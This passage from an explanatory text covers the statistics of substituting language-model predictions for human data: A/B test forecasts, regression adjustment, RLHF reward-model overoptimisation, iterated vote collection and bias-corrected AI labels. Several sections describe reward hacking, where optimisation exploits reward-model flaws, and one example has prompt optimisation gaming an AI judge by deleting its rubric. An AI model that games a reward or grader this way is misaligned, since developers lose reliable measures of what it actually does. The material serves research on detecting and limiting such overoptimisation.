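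Predictions can also screen out weak ideas before they use up a test. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer with 1,000 artificial customers each, and got the direction of the effect right about 70% of the time. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, ten of them good, and a model that correctly classifies 70% of the good ideas and 70% of the bad ones. Testing only the ideas predicted to be good takes ten tests instead of 20, and seven of those ideas are good. The team loses three good ideas, which may be acceptable if ideas are plentiful and tests are scarce.

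Hut and Masoero's artificial customers exaggerated the effects, whereas gpt-4o-mini underestimated the effect of questions, so no single correction factor will work everywhere. Calibrating the artificial customers on real customers' behaviour before each experiment reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 tests. But most of the true effects were small, so predicting no effect every time would also have removed much of the exaggeration.

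The evidence for substitution is stronger in survey research. Persson and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the results of many social-science experiments, including some run after its training data ended. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) examines 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Language models are probably better at answering survey questions about a text than at deciding whether to click on something.

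A company could also run the human test only when the prediction is unclear. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proposes launching a change untested if past experiments imply at most a 10% chance that it does no good or causes harm, and dropping it if they imply at most a 10% chance that it helps. The rule depends on how well predicted effects track real effects across experiments. In an invented example where predictions explain 60% of the variation in real effects, a company following the rule would launch 14% of changes untested, drop 6%, and run A/B tests on the other 80%.

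On 183 Upworthy tests, the predictions explained only about 2% of the variation, and the rule sent every headline to a human test, as it should with a poor predictor. This was a hard case because the AI judge had rated how clearly each headline described the article rather than how many clicks it would get.

Schultzberg also warns that once a company starts launching changes without testing them, it stops learning whether its predictions for those changes are right. So it should still test a random share of them.

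Another compromise is to run a small human pilot and use its residuals to correct the estimate, as in the earlier sections. Persson and colleagues recommend a larger pilot when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the change is unlike past ones.

### Keeping the readers and adding predictions

Arbour and colleagues recommend a safer way to use language models, similar to the adjustment for chance differences between groups in the gym example. The company runs the experiment on real people, then regresses the outcome on the version each person saw and the model's prediction for that person.

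They call the method's main advantage "do no harm". The regression gives useless predictions a coefficient close to zero, as the fitted weight does in the corrected mean, so in large samples these predictions can't make the estimate less precise. Prediction-powered estimators that fix the weight at 1 lack this protection, so they lost precision on the organ-donation and green-energy data.

Arbour and colleagues tried the regression on those two surveys, and also on a marketing email and a large online platform's new search ranking. The table shows how much the variance fell when the regression used the language model's predictions, other information about the same people, or both. The other information was personality and attitude scores for the surveys, customer records for the email, and users' earlier purchases or similar actions for the search ranking.

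| Experiment | Language model's predictions | Other information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation survey | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Green energy survey | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Marketing email | 1.1% | 2.9% | not reported |
| Search ranking | 1.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

With a 14% reduction, about 516 people give the same precision as 600. The gains are modest, and in every case the other information did at least as well as the language model. But the predictions are cheap, and adding them carries little risk if the company fixes the prompt in advance and makes the predictions without using the experiment's results.

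This method would not work with gpt-4o-mini's current headline predictions. The model predicted one click rate per headline, which can't explain why some readers who saw a headline clicked and others didn't. The site would need a separate prediction for each reader, based on something like their past clicks. The search experiment suggests using those past clicks directly first, then checking whether a language model improves the predictions.

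## Training a language model against a predictor of human preference

Upworthy's staff wrote the headlines, and the language model only predicted how well they would do. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which predictions also shape what the chatbot writes. They collect human votes between pairs of replies and fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, so that the scores make those votes as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

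Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of new replies without anyone reading them. The chatbot writes a batch of replies, training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common, and the changed chatbot writes the next batch. When PA-GP-UCB follows a prediction that is too high, a human rating soon corrects it. In chatbot training, there is no human correction until the developer collects more votes, so training can keep making a type of reply more common just because the reward model overrates it.

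### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this training can go before the replies get worse. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model, which they treated as the true one.

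They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the chatbot itself to produce higher-scoring replies. In both cases they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the replies had moved from the original chatbot's. It is zero at the start and grows as the replies become less typical of the original. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

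The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original chatbot's average score is zero, the fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

A larger α makes the early rise faster, and a larger β makes the decline earlier and steeper. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates per prompt and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which they acknowledge is probably wrong.

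Larger proxies led to higher peaks and weaker declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More labels also helped, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial gain, but training four times on the same labels brought none. Penalizing movement away from the original chatbot had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

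The gold model and the proxies all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that people would not make. If so, a chatbot optimised against real human votes could get worse sooner than these curves suggest.

### Ordinary noise and exploitable errors

Suppose that human and predicted scores for a chatbot's replies to a prompt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, and that both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Among 1,000 replies, the one with the highest predicted score has an average predicted score of about 3.24 but an average human score of only 0.7 × 3.24, or about 2.3, because its high prediction is partly luck. A developer can correct for this by regressing human scores on predictions for randomly chosen replies. Choosing from more replies still helps, since the average human score rises to about 2.7 when the reply is chosen from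 10,000.

Gao and colleagues show that if independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the true score would never fall as the proxy score rose. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer replies are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Now suppose that one reply in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. Each such reply gets a predicted score of 5, but people give it −2. The other replies follow the same normal distribution as before. The table gives the average scores of the reply with the highest prediction.

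| Candidates per prompt | Predicted score | Human score expected from the old regression | Actual human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | 3.05 | −0.43 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 3.50 | −2.00 |

The old regression works well for 10 candidates but fails completely for 1,000, because selecting from 1,000 candidates raises the share of flawed replies from 0.1% to 63%. Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem. Across all replies, the flaw lowers the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.68, and a random sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no flawed ones.

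Selection doesn't make every error worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error is harmless here too. The paper also cites work showing that, depending on how the proxy errs, the true score can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall immediately, or fall then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the replies that optimisation favours.

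An optimiser can exploit a flaw without understanding it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes automatic prompt changes that reduced an AI judge's measured error by deleting its grading rubric. The software then recorded a default middle score for everything, which happened to be closer to the human average.

### How much more votes can help

A larger set of votes makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking the best reply from a list whose true scores are independent and normally distributed, using M comparisons between pairs. They prove that the average gain is at most

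σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the largest of m normal values is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. If every reply is relevant, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by about 3%.

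The formula also suggests that more comparisons justify harder optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3, so in best-of-n sampling the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

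The theory explains why gains level off, but it is less able to explain why they reverse. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy equal to the best possible estimate of the true score given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the true average, but real reward models also make confident errors about unfamiliar replies. The experiments used no human votes, and they selected or reweighted existing replies without training a chatbot.

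### Collecting new votes as the chatbot changes

To detect and repair exploitable errors, the developer needs human ratings of the replies that optimisation now produces. In the example with 1,000 candidates, most selected replies are flawed, so rating 20 of them at random would almost certainly expose the problem. With 100 ratings, the developer could estimate the average human score to within about 0.4. The developer can then add new votes to the training data and refit the reward model.

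The refitted reward model may have a different flaw, which further training will tend to exploit, so the developer has to sample again at each stage. As with earlier audits, the sample should be random or have known selection probabilities, and the developer should keep part of it out of the reward model's training data.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with new votes before each round. If α and β are the same in every round, the final gold score is d(α − β ln d + β ln k). At the distance where the single-round score peaks, this is 1 + ln k times that score, or about 2.4 times for four rounds. The calculation is optimistic, since k cannot grow without limit and later rounds may not be as productive as the first. Ordinary noise also reduces α, and new votes don't remove that loss.

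*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter chatbot and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added labels for pairs of the latest chatbot's replies to 1,000 instructions. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the best designs kept the score above zero under heavy optimisation, but gains were fading after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

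The most reliable design fitted the reward model to all the labels so far and restarted training from the original chatbot each round. Continuing from the previous round's chatbot often failed because later training could not undo the earlier damage. Some of the best design's advantage came from having the most labels in its final reward model. But fitting the last reward model to only the newest labels also prevented the first round's collapse, which suggests that labelling current replies matters too.

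Collecting votes during training may also reduce the total number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the chatbot as votes arrive, and use the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 votes, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 votes collected in advance. They expect a million votes to match a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

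### Training on human and AI labels together

AI judges can label far more pairs than people can, and several recent methods try to remove the bias in AI labels during training. Most build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO does not avoid over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence of a similar decline in quality as DPO moves a model further from its starting point.

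*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the residual correction to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The method calculates the loss from AI labels, then subtracts the average amount by which using AI labels instead of human ones changes the loss, measured on pairs that have both. This is the corrected mean with λ = 1. If the human-labelled pairs come from a different source than the AI-labelled pairs, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs.

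In their main tests, they flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate AI errors, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. On a summarisation task, a model trained on the uncorrected mixture beat reference summaries 65.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the corrected version and 80.4% for a model trained entirely on true labels. Random flips are an easy case, because the replies people prefer still win most of the comparisons. In a more realistic test, they used a weak AI judge that agreed on 62% of pairs with a stronger AI judge, which stood in for people. The corresponding win rates on a dialogue task were 72.3%, 79.1% and 83.7%.

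These tests don't include a model trained only on the 20% of examples with true labels. With 40% of the AI labels flipped and balanced classes, the correlation between true and AI labels is about 0.2. For a simple average, the corrected mean with λ = 1 would have about 1.85 times the variance of the mean of the true labels alone. Training a model is more complicated than estimating an average, but the true labels alone might have worked just as well.

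*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for models that generate images. Its correction is equivalent to changing the training target for each human-labelled pair. If the AI gives an image a 20% chance of winning, a person chooses it, and people have labelled a quarter of all pairs, the target becomes 0.2 + 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.4. The target can therefore exceed 1, as ASB's feedback could. The table gives results on one dataset, scored by PickScore, an automatic predictor of people's preferences between images.

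| Labels used for training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Corrected AI labels roughly replaced 3,750 human ones. On a second dataset, 5,000 human labels were hardly better than 1,250, so AI labels could do little to reduce the need for human ones. The correction also kept the score from falling when many more AI labels were added. With about 1,200 human labels, increasing the AI-labelled pairs from 8,000 to 98,000 lowered the uncorrected score from 21.82 to 21.69, while the corrected score stayed near 21.9.

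Labels from CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed with people only about half the time, no better than random guessing. Yet with the correction, they raised the smaller model's score to 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Labels with almost no information about human preferences can't explain this gain, so some of it probably came from another difference in training or from chance. With the larger model, the corrected CLIP labels gave no improvement, as one would expect.

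Fixing λ at 1 may also give a weak judge too much weight. Xia and colleagues gave human labels extra weight in a related method, which is roughly like reducing λ to one-half. The summarisation win rate rose from 71.7% to 77.6%, but the change also weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain part of the gain.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in the assumed formula for how people choose between replies. Its method combines a model of preferences with a model of how the replies were generated, and converges on the right answer if either model is correct.

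Choosing which pairs to label can also bias the reward model. Suppose an AI judge overrates long replies to coding questions and underrates long replies to medical ones by the same amount. In a balanced collection, these errors cancel. If an algorithm selects mostly coding questions because they look informative, the reward model will learn to overrate length. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's errors together with human preferences, and choose pairs that are still informative about those preferences after accounting for the errors.

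Du and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. Adding the allowance to the design lowered regret by 29%, measured against a reward model fitted to earlier human votes. The practical gain was tiny, with 58.27% of new human votes predicted correctly, compared with 58.22% when the pairs were chosen at random. The method also relied on 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and AI labels, which the budget did not include. A developer without such a collection would have to spend much more on human labels.

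There is little evidence that corrected AI labels produce models people prefer. Xia and colleagues measured success with language models and a sentiment classifier, while Pham and colleagues used automatic scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model trained on AI labels could therefore do well in these tests partly because the evaluator and the labeller have similar biases.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains chatbots on labels from a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, and includes a small human evaluation. With one training method, people preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on 50,000 original labels, but with DPO they preferred the one trained on the original labels. Repeating all of the study's automatic comparisons with people would take about 20,000 judgements. Even with the 8–25%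 savings that Zhou and colleagues measured for AI judges on Chatbot Arena, it would take at least 15,000.
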